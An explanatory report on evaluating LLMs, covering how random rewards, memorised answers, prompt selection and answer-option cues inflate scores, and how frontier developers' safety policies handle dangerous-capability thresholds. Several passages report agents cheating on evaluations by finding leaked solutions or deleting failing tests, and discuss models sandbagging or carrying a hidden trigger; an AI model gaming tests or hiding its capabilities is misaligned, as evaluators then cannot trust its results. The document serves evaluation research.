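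Wu and colleagues conclude that memorisation is the main cause of the gains on MATH-500. But their new problems, unlike those in MATH-500, are long chains of operations with answers such as 8586.00036544592. Writing code that the model cannot run may not help much with these, so the result also fits the idea that random rewards strengthen a habit that happens to suit MATH-500.

The two AIME tests are more closely comparable because they come from the same competition in different years. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points on the 2024 problems, some of which it had memorised. On the 2025 problems, which were written after the model's training data ended, only the correct reward raised its score by more than 4.5 points. This supports the memorisation account, but each test has only 30 problems, so 10.2 points is about three problems.

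In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for memorized answers inside the model. As they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by rewarding wrong answers, it assigned higher probability to the correct answers to MATH-500 but got worse at predicting the text as a whole. Llama got worse at both. Comparing Qwen's activations before and after training suggested that it starts to retrieve a stored answer in layers 18 to 20.

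The researchers then restored part of the original weights in those layers. Accuracy fell from 98% to 86% on MATH-500 questions that the model had learned to answer during training, and from 88% to 72% on similar questions from MinervaMath, but stayed at 70% on LiveMathBench. Almost any damage to the model could have lowered accuracy on questions picked because the trained model got them right, but the unchanged result on LiveMathBench makes that explanation less likely.

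In a more careful test, Yan and colleagues weakened 50 neurons in layer 19, but only when the activations suggested that the model was recalling a memorised problem. They did so on 79 of the 128 MATH-500 questions that had gone from wrong to right, and on none of the problems from AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench. The model then got 19 of the 128 wrong again, so recall seems to explain some of the gain. The other 109 answers stayed correct, which means that either the intervention only partly blocked recall or most of the gain had another cause.

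Their choice of MinervaMath as a second memorised test is also questionable. They selected it because its scores changed a lot during training, but when Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60% of each problem's text, it could complete only 0.4% of the problems. A large gain on a test that the model can't reproduce looks more like a change in how it solves problems than like memorisation.

### The starting model

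According to Chen and colleagues, strong models benefit from random rewards and weak ones don't, whichever family they belong to. They used random rewards to train a Llama model that had already learned to reason from a stronger model's solutions. Without clipping, its score on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training became unstable and the score collapsed. It also improved with clipping. The much smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not improve in the same way, although it had probably seen the test. The Llama model may have seen MATH-500 too, so this experiment doesn't rule out memorisation, but it suggests that having seen the test is not enough for random rewards to raise a model's score.

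Chen and colleagues explain the pattern by counting the rewards that go to wrong solutions. If n of G solutions are correct, the correct ones lose n(G − n)/G of their total advantage on average when rewards are random instead of accurate. With 16 solutions, they lose 4 when half are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. But n(G − n)/G is all the advantage that accurate rewards would have given them, so random rewards push correct solutions neither up nor down on average, however strong the model is. The formula may explain why training is smoother for strong models, but it doesn't explain why they improve.

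*Probe with Participation Trophies* tested this account by giving two versions of OLMo-2-7B the same training signal. The earlier version came from the end of pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from general text. The later version had trained on another 5 billion tokens of text chosen for quality and relevance to tasks. Each version wrote solutions to newly generated school arithmetic problems, and a computer assigned the rewards at random. The researchers then trained both versions on both sets of solutions, 16 times each.

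| Who wrote the solutions | Average gain of the earlier version (from 2.5%) | Average gain of the later version (from 13.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 0.6 points | 4.5 points |
| Later version | 2.9 points | 13.7 points |

The later version improved more with either set. Something about that version itself must have made it easier to improve, because both versions had the same solutions with the same rewards, and the test problems were new, so neither version could have memorised them.

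A model's score is not a good guide to this property. Two other versions of OLMo-2 both scored 3.5% before training with correct rewards, but their best runs then reached 8.5% and 55%.

The effect of random rewards on OLMo is also very uneven. When the later version wrote new solutions as it trained, four of eight runs ended between 59% and 77.5%, and the average gain was 26.8 points. But across 12 versions from the same stage of training, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8, and only three versions gained more than 10 points on average. This looks a lot like the aimless drift that the theory predicts, with some runs finding by chance a much better way of working that the model can easily reach.

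The instructions in the prompt can make this more likely. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the training problems with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, the score on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When they replaced the instruction as well, no run ever scored above 23%. The model in the successful runs can't have learned to solve any particular problem, because it was given none in training. It may have learned to respond more usefully to the instruction.

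### Why deleting the problem doesn't settle it

Random rewards seem to strengthen a way of solving problems, which makes this a case of a prior over strategies. None of the explanations above involves a preference for certain answers. The answers to MATH-500 differ from problem to problem, so a model that always gave the same one would score close to zero.

The input-removal control can't show which explanation is right. Without the problem, a model can neither write code to solve it nor recall a stored answer to it, so it will score about zero both before and after training. The input-dependent gain is therefore the full 21.4 points under either explanation. Deleting only the end of the problem is more useful, because a model can't work out the answer to an incomplete question but may still recall it.

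Single-vector experiments by Sinii and colleagues show that a change of strategy can be very small. Their last-layer vector mostly makes Qwen2.5-Math-7B start its solutions with "To", yet it closed more than half of the gap between the original model and a fully trained one. A vector one layer earlier also promoted line breaks and the symbols that begin Python comments. Sinii and colleagues trained these vectors with correct rewards, so the results don't explain what random rewards do. They show that much of the gain from correct rewards can come from how a model begins and lays out its solutions.

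The effect of such a change depends on the model. On Llama-3.1-8B, the last-layer vector favoured "Step" and closed only a modest part of the gap. Adding a full set of vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B to the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B produced 74% of the gain that the model got from its own vectors. The same set worsened the performance of the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B.

An evaluator can test whether a strengthened habit is useful by suppressing it and asking the same questions again. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) did this in *Intervention-Certified Amplification* with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small general-purpose model that they trained with a mixture of worked examples and rewards. They had removed all Python blocks from the examples, but the trained model still wrote code in 29% of its solutions to MATH-500, even though it couldn't run the code. An added instruction stopped it from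 writing code on 113 of these problems, and its accuracy on them rose by 10.6 points. Accuracy fell by 1.2 points on problems where it wrote no code with or without the instruction, so the instruction itself didn't cause the improvement.

The habit was harmful overall for this model, but code helped on counting and probability problems. The researchers used these measurements to give less weight during training to examples where the habit did harm. The share of solutions with code fell to 11.2%, and accuracy rose from 47.5% to 49.3%. When they shuffled the measurements among the examples, accuracy was only 46.1%.

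### Controls that can separate the explanations

Five other controls are more informative here than deleting the problem. The table shows what each should find if a single explanation is right.

| Control | Training strengthened a useful habit | The model recalls memorised problems | Correct rewards taught a new skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh problems of the same kind | Gain mostly remains | Gain disappears | Gain remains |
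| Other model families | Gain only where the habit exists and works | Gain only where the model has seen the test | Gain in most families |
| Partial problems | Few right answers | Many right answers | Few right answers |
| Random rewards instead of correct ones | Similar gain | Similar gain | Much smaller gain |
| Many samples from the original model | It already solves most of the same problems | It already solves most of the same problems | It rarely solves the new ones |

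*Spurious Rewards* recommends the random-reward baseline as a routine check. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, correct rewards raised the score by only 7.7 points more than random ones did. With 500 questions, the 95% interval for that difference is about 2 to 13 points, and it would be wider if it included variation between training runs. For the earlier version of OLMo-2, correct rewards raised the score on new arithmetic problems by an average of 79.5 points and random rewards by 4.3, so nearly all of the gain required information about which answers were right. An evaluator needs several random-reward runs because their results vary so much. With the later version of OLMo-2, the effect of random rewards ranged from almost nothing to more than quadrupling the score, depending on the run.

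The size of a gain also depends on the model's starting score. Wu and colleagues found that the standard chat format lowered the scores of the untrained Qwen models considerably, and that reinforcement learning mostly returned Qwen2.5-Math-7B to the level it already reached without the format. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that an irrelevant prompt raised the same model's score on MATH-500 by 19.4 points over the default prompt, nearly as much as training with random rewards did. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that anyone who claims to have improved a model's reasoning should at least beat the score that the original model gets with a few worked examples in its prompt.

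Drawing many samples from the original model shows whether it could already solve the problems it seems to have learned during training. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems the model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has an 81% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. If the trained model gets such problems right 80% of the time on the first attempt, it may just have become more consistent.

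Yue and colleagues (2025) used this kind of comparison to question whether reinforcement learning takes models beyond what they could already do. Wu and colleagues adopted it, using 16 samples as a rough ceiling. On their new arithmetic problems, correct rewards took Qwen2.5-Math-7B above that ceiling and random rewards did not. The long decimal answers make lucky guesses unlikely, whereas a model guessing at random among ten possible answers would be right at least once in 16 attempts 81% of the time. But 16 samples can miss a skill that the model rarely uses. If it solves a problem once in every 100 attempts, the chance of seeing a correct solution is only 15% with 16 samples, compared with 92% with 256.

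## How do evaluators elicit dangerous capabilities, and which false gains do they check for?

Evaluators who test for dangerous capabilities worry most about missing one. AISI calls avoiding underestimation a key priority, since a malicious user might later bring out an ability that a weak test missed. Most of the published guidance is therefore about raising scores. It also includes checks for false gains, but these are mainly for detecting overfitted prompts, memorised answers and bugs, and a gain from a stronger default prior would pass nearly all of them.

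### From baseline to final score

Under AISI's checklist, evaluators first design the experiment by establishing a baseline, choosing a type of analysis and running a pilot study. They then fix egregious failures, make sure the model uses its tools properly, and try every prompting technique that could help, including asking the model to reason step by step. They record both positive and negative results and check for data leakage.

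AISI also considers who could achieve a given gain. An attacker may lack the expertise to write a good prompt or recognise a good answer, or the computing power to run several copies of a model that criticise each other. A gain that requires that expertise and computing power is weak evidence about what a novice could do.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union, gives rough sizes for the question sets. Evaluators read the model's answers to two to five exploratory items by hand. They choose prompts and settings on a tuning set, typically 70–80% of the items, and calculate the final score on the remaining 20–30%, which they should not look at until then. The guidance calls tuning and reporting on the same items one of the most common and consequential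 mistakes in elicitation.

### The best of fifty equal prompts

Suppose a test has 200 questions, and a model's true accuracy is 30% with every one of 50 prompts. The prompts are equally good, but their measured scores differ by chance, with a standard error of 3.2 points. An evaluator who reports the highest score should expect about

p + e × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the true accuracy, n is the number of questions and e is the average highest value among that many random draws from a standard bell curve.

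| Prompts tried | e | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 30.0% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 35.0% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 37.3% |
| 200 | 2.75 | 38.9% |

The table treats the scores as independent. Scores on the same questions are usually correlated, which reduces the inflation. With a correlation of 0.5, the best of 50 scores would average 35.2%.

Testing the winning prompt on new questions brings the expected score back to 30%, but makes the score less precise. If the evaluator tunes on 150 questions and keeps 50 for the final score, the standard error is 6.5 points, twice what it would be with all 200. Evaluators with a large test can hold out more questions, and the percentages in the international guidance are only a starting point.

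Using a separate evaluation set doesn't rule out false gains from a bias that helps on both sets, such as a preference for long options. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) found that always choosing the longest of the four options scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, a test of hazardous biology knowledge.

Choosing prompts by their scores could lead an evaluator to underestimate a model. Suppose one prompt makes the model pick the longest option and scores 46%, while another makes it use biology knowledge and scores 43%. The evaluator would keep the first prompt and discard the one that elicited the knowledge. So even evaluators who only want to avoid missing a capability have a reason to check for prior amplification.

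### Repairing failures

METR (2024), a US research organisation that tests models for dangerous autonomous abilities, published more detailed guidelines for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out long tasks. Under these guidelines, evaluators improve the agent on a development set of tasks, then run it on a separate test set. They read the failed runs and sort them by cause.

| Cause of failure | Example | What happens to the test score |
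|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The model refuses, or submits an answer without checking it | The evaluators fix the problem and rerun the task, or count the run as a success |
| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | The failure stays |
| Tradeoff | The agent uses one tool too often | The evaluators either repair it as if it were spurious, or try to fix it on the development tasks and let any later failures stand |

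METR uses the pattern of a model's mistakes to recognise spurious failures. A bad habit produces repeated mistakes, mostly in the same direction, such as always assuming that a task should be easier than it is. If a model sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates how much text an approach will need, METR counts the failure as real. This is close to the distinction between criterion and sensitivity in signal detection theory. A model with a consistent bias may still have the skill, but errors in both directions suggest that it can't tell the cases apart.

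However, these repairs can create false gains because evaluators rerun only failed tasks. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of success on each of 100 tasks and fails 70 of them. The evaluators decide that half of those failures are spurious, apply a fix that has no effect, and rerun those 35 tasks. On average, 10.5 of them succeed by luck, so the score rises from 30% to 40.5%. If the evaluators instead reran all 100 tasks with the same fix, the expected score would stay at 30%.

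The suggested outside review might not reveal this, because it checks whether the evaluators had good reasons for counting runs as failures. METR is stricter about removing successes. It allows evaluators to change and rerun a suspiciously easy task only if there is a clear bug or if a new human baseline shows that the task has become significantly easier. METR worries that developers, who may want low scores on dangerous capabilities, would dismiss inconvenient successes as spurious.

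Many tradeoffs are priors over strategies, which raises a different problem. For example, an agent might do arithmetic directly when it should write code. If evaluators correct this separately on each test task, they decide which method fits, and that decision may be part of the skill being tested. Correcting the habit on the development set is a better test of whether the agent can choose for itself.

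METR lists several warning signs of inflated scores. Success on very hard tasks, or large swings between runs, such as scores of 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10, may mean that a lucky guess can score well. A much higher score on the development set suggests overfitting. An agent that reasons poorly but scores highly, or that quotes a published solution at length, may have memorised the task. METR advises against treating a high score alone as proof of memorisation.

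METR called its recommendations informed guesses and had not tested whether its categories of failure behave as expected. The guidelines' companion page, *Resources*, acknowledges that the procedure may underestimate a model's capabilities if evaluators miss an easy improvement, and overestimate them if evaluators wrongly treat real failures as spurious.

### When a score can serve as an upper bound

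Redwood Research distinguishes two reasons why a model might perform better in real use than in a test. People might modify it or prompt it more skilfully than the evaluators did. The model might also receive inputs that bring out behaviour it didn't show in the test, perhaps because it was sandbagging.

To assess the danger from people, evaluators use their own team as a stand-in for attackers. Redwood's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors, who would probably be more numerous and more skilled than the lone terrorists they represent. No team can represent everyone who will ever work on the model, so Redwood recommends repeating the tests as elicitation methods improve. Retesting works only while the developer controls the weights. Using a team as a stand-in also makes it less important whether training unlocked a skill or taught it, because attackers who could carry out the same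 training could use the skill either way.

The danger from the model's own behaviour is harder to bound. Redwood considers a developer with ten dangerous tasks who uses five to train the model and five to test it. The test set includes collusion with other AI systems, and the model does badly on it. This doesn't prove that the model can't collude, because it might sandbag only on that task, and training on the other five wouldn't have stopped it.

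Training a model on tasks more similar to the one being tested makes hidden sandbagging less likely, but it may also teach the model the skill the evaluator is trying to measure. Redwood suspects that even GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, could be trained to behave harmfully whenever "2024" appears in its prompt. Because the model would have learned this in training, its success wouldn't show that the original model could have done it.

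Human demonstrations can also limit a model's performance. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human participants. Training the agents to imitate people might remove a strategy that works well for them.

Redwood's analysis is almost entirely about scores that are too low. That makes sense when the score is used as an upper bound, because prior amplification only loosens the bound. But anyone who uses the score to estimate what the model can do needs further checks.

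| Step | Main purpose | Would it catch prior amplification? |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Measures the size of the gain | No, but it supplies half of the four-cell test |
| Separate tuning and evaluation questions | Removes the inflation from choosing the best prompt | No, if both sets favour the same answers |
| Repairing spurious failures | Prevents underestimation | No, and it can add false gains |
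| Reading transcripts | Finds bugs, refusals and memorised answers | Sometimes, if the reasoning doesn't support the answer |
| Looking for lucky guesses on hard tasks | Finds tasks that are easier than they seem | Sometimes |
| Training on examples and testing on different tasks | Limits how much the training can teach | Only if the answer mix also changes |
| Removing the question | Measures what the model scores without it | Yes |

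### Hazardous biology without the questions

O'Brien and colleagues applied the last of these checks to WMDP-Bio, which has 1,273 questions with four options each. They gave three language models the options without the questions. Guessing would score 25%, but Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.7%, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%. Meta says Llama 3.3's training data ends in December 2023, three months before WMDP became public, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain that model's score.

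All three models were right on 405 questions, or 31.8% of the test. If each model's correct answers had been spread across the questions at random, all three would have been right on only about 179. Many of the same questions must have been easy for all three, either because the options contained common cues or because any model that knew some biology could recognise the right one.

The usual expert baseline of 60.5% comes from only two specialists, who had up to a week and no outside resources. Llama 3.3 came within six points of it without being given the questions. Always choosing the longest option scored 21 points above chance, compared with 35.5 points above chance for the experts. A developer could not conclude from a score of 50% alone that a model had much knowledge of the material.

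O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 questions, leaving a "robust" set of 868. They used it to test 6.9-billion-parameter models that they had trained from scratch, one on ordinary data and others on data from which they had filtered out text on dangerous biology.

| Model, with questions and options | All 1,273 questions | 405 shortcut questions | 868 robust questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
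| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |

The unfiltered model scored less than eight points below the experts on the full test. On the robust set, its score fell by almost ten points to 43.2%, which is 18 points above chance. Comparing that score with the expert baseline would be unfair because the experts answered the full test and may have benefited from the same easy questions. For a fair comparison, they would need to take the 868 robust questions separately.

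The robust set also contains shortcuts. The three models' overall scores imply that Llama 3.3 still gets 33.5% of the robust questions right from the options alone, and the other two get 28.7% and 26.8%. When shown the questions as well, the filtered models scored about 34%, which is above 25% but only weak evidence that they retained any dangerous knowledge.

The 405 discarded questions still measured some knowledge of biology. Strong filtering lowered the score on them by 24 points, compared with 8.5 on the robust questions. If a model could answer them just by picking the longest option, removing biology from its training should have made little difference. One discarded question asks what a certain enzyme does in influenza replication. The correct option is one of the longest, but it is also the only accurate description of how the virus copies itself, so a model that knows basic virology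 could choose it without seeing the question.

The filter therefore removes some real knowledge along with the shortcuts, as the options-only results on general benchmarks suggest it would. Neither 52.8% nor 43.2% is the model's "true" score. As with the cleaned image benchmarks, the four-cell test on all 1,273 questions would measure a gain better.

### Testing elicitation on models that lack the knowledge

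Evaluators can use password-locked models to test whether a method elicits a skill the model is known to have. They can use the filtered models to check for false gains, because those models were trained without most of the relevant knowledge. If a method raises their scores without supplying that knowledge, the gain is probably false.

O'Brien and colleagues found such a case with latent-space attacks, which add changes to the model's activations at several layers. They optimised these changes to give correct answers to 32 held-out questions, then applied the same changes to every test question, so the method resembles a set of steering vectors. The method was surprisingly effective at raising the filtered models' scores on the multiple-choice test.

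The gain did not appear in a second version of the test, in which the model never sees the options together. The researchers calculated the probability the model gave to each option's text as an answer, adjusted for length, and counted the most probable option as the model's choice. They left out questions that make sense only with the options listed, such as those with "both A and C" as an option, which left 1,076 questions. Before any attack, the filtered models scored at about chance on this version.

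The researchers suspect that the attacks taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice questions. The results fit this explanation, although the researchers had to optimise the attacks separately for questions with and without listed options, and scores on questions without them may be harder to improve. An evaluator who saw only the multiple-choice scores could easily have concluded that the attacks had recovered hidden knowledge.

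O'Brien and colleagues also had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite biology papers to contain false information, expecting that training the filtered models on them would lower their scores. The training often raised the scores instead. They suggest that exposure to the language of biology made the models better at exploiting cues in the tests. Some true facts may also have survived the rewriting, so the gain wasn't necessarily all false. The experiment is still a warning about fine-tuning as an elicitation method, because a higher score after training on biology papers need not come from the facts in those papers.

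Training on the multiple-choice format alone had a much smaller effect. The researchers trained two models on 98,764 multiple-choice documents from MMLU, after removing those that matched their biology filter. Scores on the robust set rose by 2.1 points for the unfiltered model and 2.0 for a filtered one. Both models had already seen many multiple-choice questions in their original training, so a model that hadn't might gain more.

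These models are small, and filtering can't guarantee that they have no relevant knowledge. But an evaluator with access to one could run the whole elicitation procedure on it and see how much its score rises. METR recommends trying the procedure on a reference model, but if that model may already have the skill, evaluators can't use it to measure how often the procedure produces false gains.

### Why a working result is harder to fake

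Test formats differ greatly in how much response bias can inflate a score.

| Format | What a model can score without reading the question |
|---|---|
| Yes/no, with 70% of the correct answers "yes" | 70%, by always answering "yes" |
| Four options, with the correct letters evenly spread | 25%, by always choosing one letter |
| Four options on WMDP-Bio | 46%, by always choosing the longest |
| Select every correct statement from a list of 4 to 10 | 0.1% to 7%, by choosing statements at random |
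| Produce a working program or design | Close to zero, unless one result solves many tasks |

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tests Beam, an open-weight model, for biological risk using questions that list several statements. On one 200-question test about laboratory biology, a model gets credit for a question only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect ones. Beam scored 48.5%, compared with an expert reference score of 33%. A simple preference for some answers could explain very little of Beam's score.

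Bias still affects scores in this format when a model has some skill. Suppose a question has two true statements and three false ones, and a model separates true from false with a d′ of 1.28. If its threshold for selecting a statement is so high that it selects only 30% of true statements, it will get about 8% of such questions completely right. With a lower threshold, at which it selects 68% of them, it will get 23%. Lowering the threshold further reduces the score because the model selects too many false statements.

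Reflection AI's priorities were typical. It ran each model at its highest reasoning effort, with up to 65,536 tokens per answer. The marking script missed some models' answers because they had copied a dollar sign from the answer template, so Reflection AI removed the sign to avoid underestimating those models. It also ran every test three times and pooled the attempts, which avoids inflating scores by reporting only the best run. The general description of its biology tests doesn't mention running them with the questions removed.

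Agent tasks often also check whether the result works. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on three biology tasks that major AI developers also use in their own evaluations. In one, the agent writes a program for a laboratory robot that joins pieces of DNA, and a script checks the volumes, equipment and steps. Always leaning towards "yes" would not raise an agent's score here.

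The researchers then ran three experiments in a real laboratory using code written by OpenAI's o4-mini, and all three produced the intended DNA. The success rate was higher than in simulation, perhaps because a person ran each program and sent any error messages back to the model. In the simulated task, the model could have run these checks itself but didn't always. Skipping them looks like one of METR's spurious failures, and correcting it brought out a skill that led to a physical result.

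Beating the human baseline on these tasks is less impressive than it sounds, because the experts averaged only 33%, 22% and 20% and had at most five hours per task. They were biologists who could write Python, and some of their mistakes were programming errors. The results also don't show whether GPT-5.4 and two Claude models could do a task about evading the safety screening of DNA orders, because they refused every attempt.

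### Where agent tasks still leak

Scoring by result only works if the agent can't get the result by cheating. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science reports that agents have searched for answers online, removed tests that their code failed, and found solution files left in the test environment. It recommends turning off internet access where the task doesn't need it, isolating the environment, and using language models to scan transcripts for cheating.

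SWE-bench, which asks agents to repair real bugs in open-source software, had a leak of this kind. An agent could look through a project's version history and find the later change that fixed the bug. Scores alone would not have revealed this, but NIST, the US standards agency, notes that public transcripts let outsiders later check how much it had affected the leaderboard.

Memorisation is harder to judge. The agents in Liu and colleagues' study did best on tasks with well-documented methods and worst on the screening task, which has no published protocol. A model that remembers a standard method and applies it to new DNA has a usable skill, even though it invented nothing, but remembering the solution to one test item doesn't help it with other tasks. Evaluators can separate these cases by changing the details of each task, which would also expose a fixed sequence of moves like the one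 that won at tic-tac-toe in the sandbagging experiment.

Agent tasks can also reward a bias when the final answer is simple. If the agent only has to report whether a network contains a vulnerable computer, a tendency to answer yes will raise its score if most of the test networks contain one. Requiring the agent to break in and retrieve a secret string removes this problem, because the agent can't guess the string.

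Evaluators can adapt the input-removal control to agents by taking away something an honest solution needs. In a hacking test, they can run the agent against a copy of the program with the vulnerability fixed. If the grader still records a success, the agent either found a different vulnerability or got the secret string through a leak, and the transcript should show which. In a design task, they can give the agent a different target and grade its work against the original. If the agent still passes, it did not use the target it was given.

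## What should a bias-driven gain mean for a capability threshold?

A gain that comes only from bias is not evidence that a model has crossed a capability threshold. But it can still prevent an evaluator from showing that the model is below the threshold, and developers sometimes add safeguards for that reason alone. Current policies focus on scores that are too low and cover scores that are too high in much less detail.

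### What the current policies require

Anthropic defines its thresholds by what a model could do in the real world. One threshold in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026; version 3.4, effective July 2026) covers systems that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic writes that it can't yet say in detail beforehand which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. Instead, it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that discusses whether it believes its models have crossed one. The policy sets no standard for elicitation, a word that appears only in its log of past changes.

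Earlier versions of the RSP were stricter. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026) explains that the first version matched capability levels to required safeguards and committed Anthropic to pausing if it couldn't put them in place in time. It also had specific testing rules, such as using 1% of compute for elicitation. In 2024, Anthropic replaced these rules with a general requirement to match the effort it expected from potential adversaries.

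Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI decides in advance which scores on its automated tests suggest that a model may have reached a threshold. An internal advisory group then weighs the scores with other evidence and can ask for deeper studies, such as laboratory work. OpenAI wants evaluations with "high precision and high recall". Precision is the share of flagged crossings that are real, and recall is the share of real crossings that are flagged, so a test that counts bias as skill falls short of this aim.

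The same framework treats the result of one round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what people may later get out of the model. That is reasonable if the score reflects skill. But a score inflated by an answer bias may be higher than anything the model could achieve in real use, so it can't be relied on as a lower bound.

In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, and kept the first as its foundation. The framework reports that OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" a crossing, even without direct evidence of one. It also notes that some evaluations can help rule out a crossing but can't establish one.

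Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets alert thresholds, which should go off before a model reaches a level that could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The company wants its evaluations to be conservative because others may put far more effort into elicitation than it puts into assessing risk. When an alert goes off, the company assesses how close the model is to the critical level. If the model is still far from it and the risks remain acceptable, the company may change the alert threshold. This is the clearest procedure for a false alarm among these company policies, but the decision rests mostly on internal judgment, as the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026) points out.

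The most detailed rules on elicitation are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). The Code is voluntary, but CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that regulators will assume developers who follow it comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the signatories.

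Signatories must use elicitation techniques that "minimise the risk of under-elicitation" and the risk that a model deceives its evaluators. Their elicitation must at least match the abilities of the relevant attackers and the expected use of the model. Their safety margins must allow for under-elicitation, and their evaluation teams need the budget to fix bugs and refusals that could artificially lower scores. The Code has no equivalent rules for artificially high scores.

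The Code does require evaluations to have internal validity, though, and it gives "controlling for confounding variables and mitigating spurious correlation" as one example of how to show this. An input-removal control does that. A developer could therefore use the Code to justify running one, but skipping it would not clearly break any rule.

### Ruling a crossing out and ruling it in

An evaluator needs an upper bound on a model's skill to show that it is below a threshold, but needs good evidence of at least the threshold level of skill to show that it is above. Mistaking bias for skill, or skill for bias, therefore affects the two conclusions differently.

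| Error | When trying to show the model is below the threshold | When trying to show it is above | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluator reads bias as skill | The upper bound is too high, so a safe model may fail to clear it | A false alarm | Mostly the developer, and users who wait longer or get a more restricted model |
| The evaluator reads skill as bias | The upper bound is too low, so a dangerous model may pass | A missed crossing | Mostly the public, who may face an attack without safeguards in place |

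Often the evidence supports neither conclusion. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but wrote that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so required more subjective judgments than it would like. Anthropic still published a report on the model's sabotage risks, similar to the analysis that a crossing would have required. It therefore acted on its uncertainty without declaring that the model had crossed the threshold.

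Thresholds also concern a model's level of skill, while most of the controls in the earlier sections measure a gain. A model may have been above a threshold before elicitation, even if the whole gain from elicitation was bias. Or elicitation may have produced a real gain on top of an already inflated starting score. Evaluators therefore need to run the controls on both the original and the elicited model.

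### A score of 72% with a trigger at 70%

Suppose a developer will strengthen its safeguards if a model scores 70% on a test of 500 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. After elicitation, the model scores 72%. The evaluators then find 200 questions that other models can answer from the options alone, and remove them. On the remaining 300, the model scores 61%.

| Questions | Number | Correct | Score | 95% interval |
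|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full test | 500 | 360 | 72% | 68.1–75.9% |
| Answerable without the question | 200 | 177 | 88.5% | 84.1–92.9% |
| The rest | 300 | 183 | 61% | 55.5–66.5% |

A cautious reader would apply the safeguards, because the developer can't rule out that the model has crossed the threshold. Even if every correct answer reflected skill, the developer would need a score of 66.4% or lower to show with 95% confidence that the model's true accuracy is below 70%.

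A strict reader would want the developer to show that the model crossed the threshold, and the developer hasn't done that either. A model with a true accuracy of exactly 70% would score 72% or more about 18% of the time. Being 95% confident that the true accuracy is above 70% requires a score of at least 73.4%. The 61% adds to the doubt, because the model may have got many of the other correct answers from cues in the options.

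A score of 61% on the remaining questions does not show that the model is below the threshold, as the strict reader might go on to argue, because the developer set the 70% trigger for the full test and the remaining questions may be harder. Suppose the developer chose 70% because specialists whose level of skill would be dangerous in a model averaged that score. If those specialists got 85% of the removed questions right and 60% of the others, their overall score would be 70%. A model with their skill would then score 60% on the remaining questions, so this model's 61% leaves the result as inconclusive as before.

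If the specialists scored 70% on both sets, the 61% would instead be good evidence that the model knows less than they do. The developer therefore needs to score the specialists on the same 300 questions. It should also test them on the answer options without the questions, since people can use the same cues as models.

The three scores alone leave a wide range for how many questions the model answered from knowledge. If none of the 177 correct answers to the removed questions depended on knowledge, the model has shown knowledge on at most 183 of the 500 questions, or 36.6%. If all of them did, the figure could be as high as 72%. As the WMDP-Bio results suggested, the truth is probably somewhere in between.

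A better approach is to rewrite the 200 questions to cover the same material without options that give away the answer. If the model then gets 140 of them right, its total is 323 out of 500, or 64.6%, which is low enough to rule out a true accuracy of 70%. If it gets 170 right, its total is 70.6%, and a true accuracy of 70% can't be ruled out. The specialists would have to take the new version too, because rewriting can also change the difficulty.

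Until those results are in, the cautious and strict readers can agree that the developer should apply the safeguards and record that it has "not ruled out" a crossing, without claiming that the model has reached the threshold. Even a clear pass would only show that the model does well on a written test, while the threshold is about helping someone make a weapon.

### The case for counting every gain

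Some evaluators might reasonably ignore the distinction between bias and skill when they decide on safeguards. A missed crossing could cost lives, while a false alarm costs money and time. Let M be the cost of a missed crossing, F the cost of a false alarm and p the probability that the model has crossed. Adding safeguards is the better choice when

p > F / (F + M)

If missing a crossing is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act whenever p, the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, is above 1/21, or about 4.8%. If an input-removal control lowers p from 50% to 15%, the evidence for a crossing is much weaker, but the developer should still act because p remains above 4.8%.

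Attackers also don't care why a model succeeds, as long as it helps them. And a simple rule that counts every point gives developers less room to explain away a score that would delay a release.

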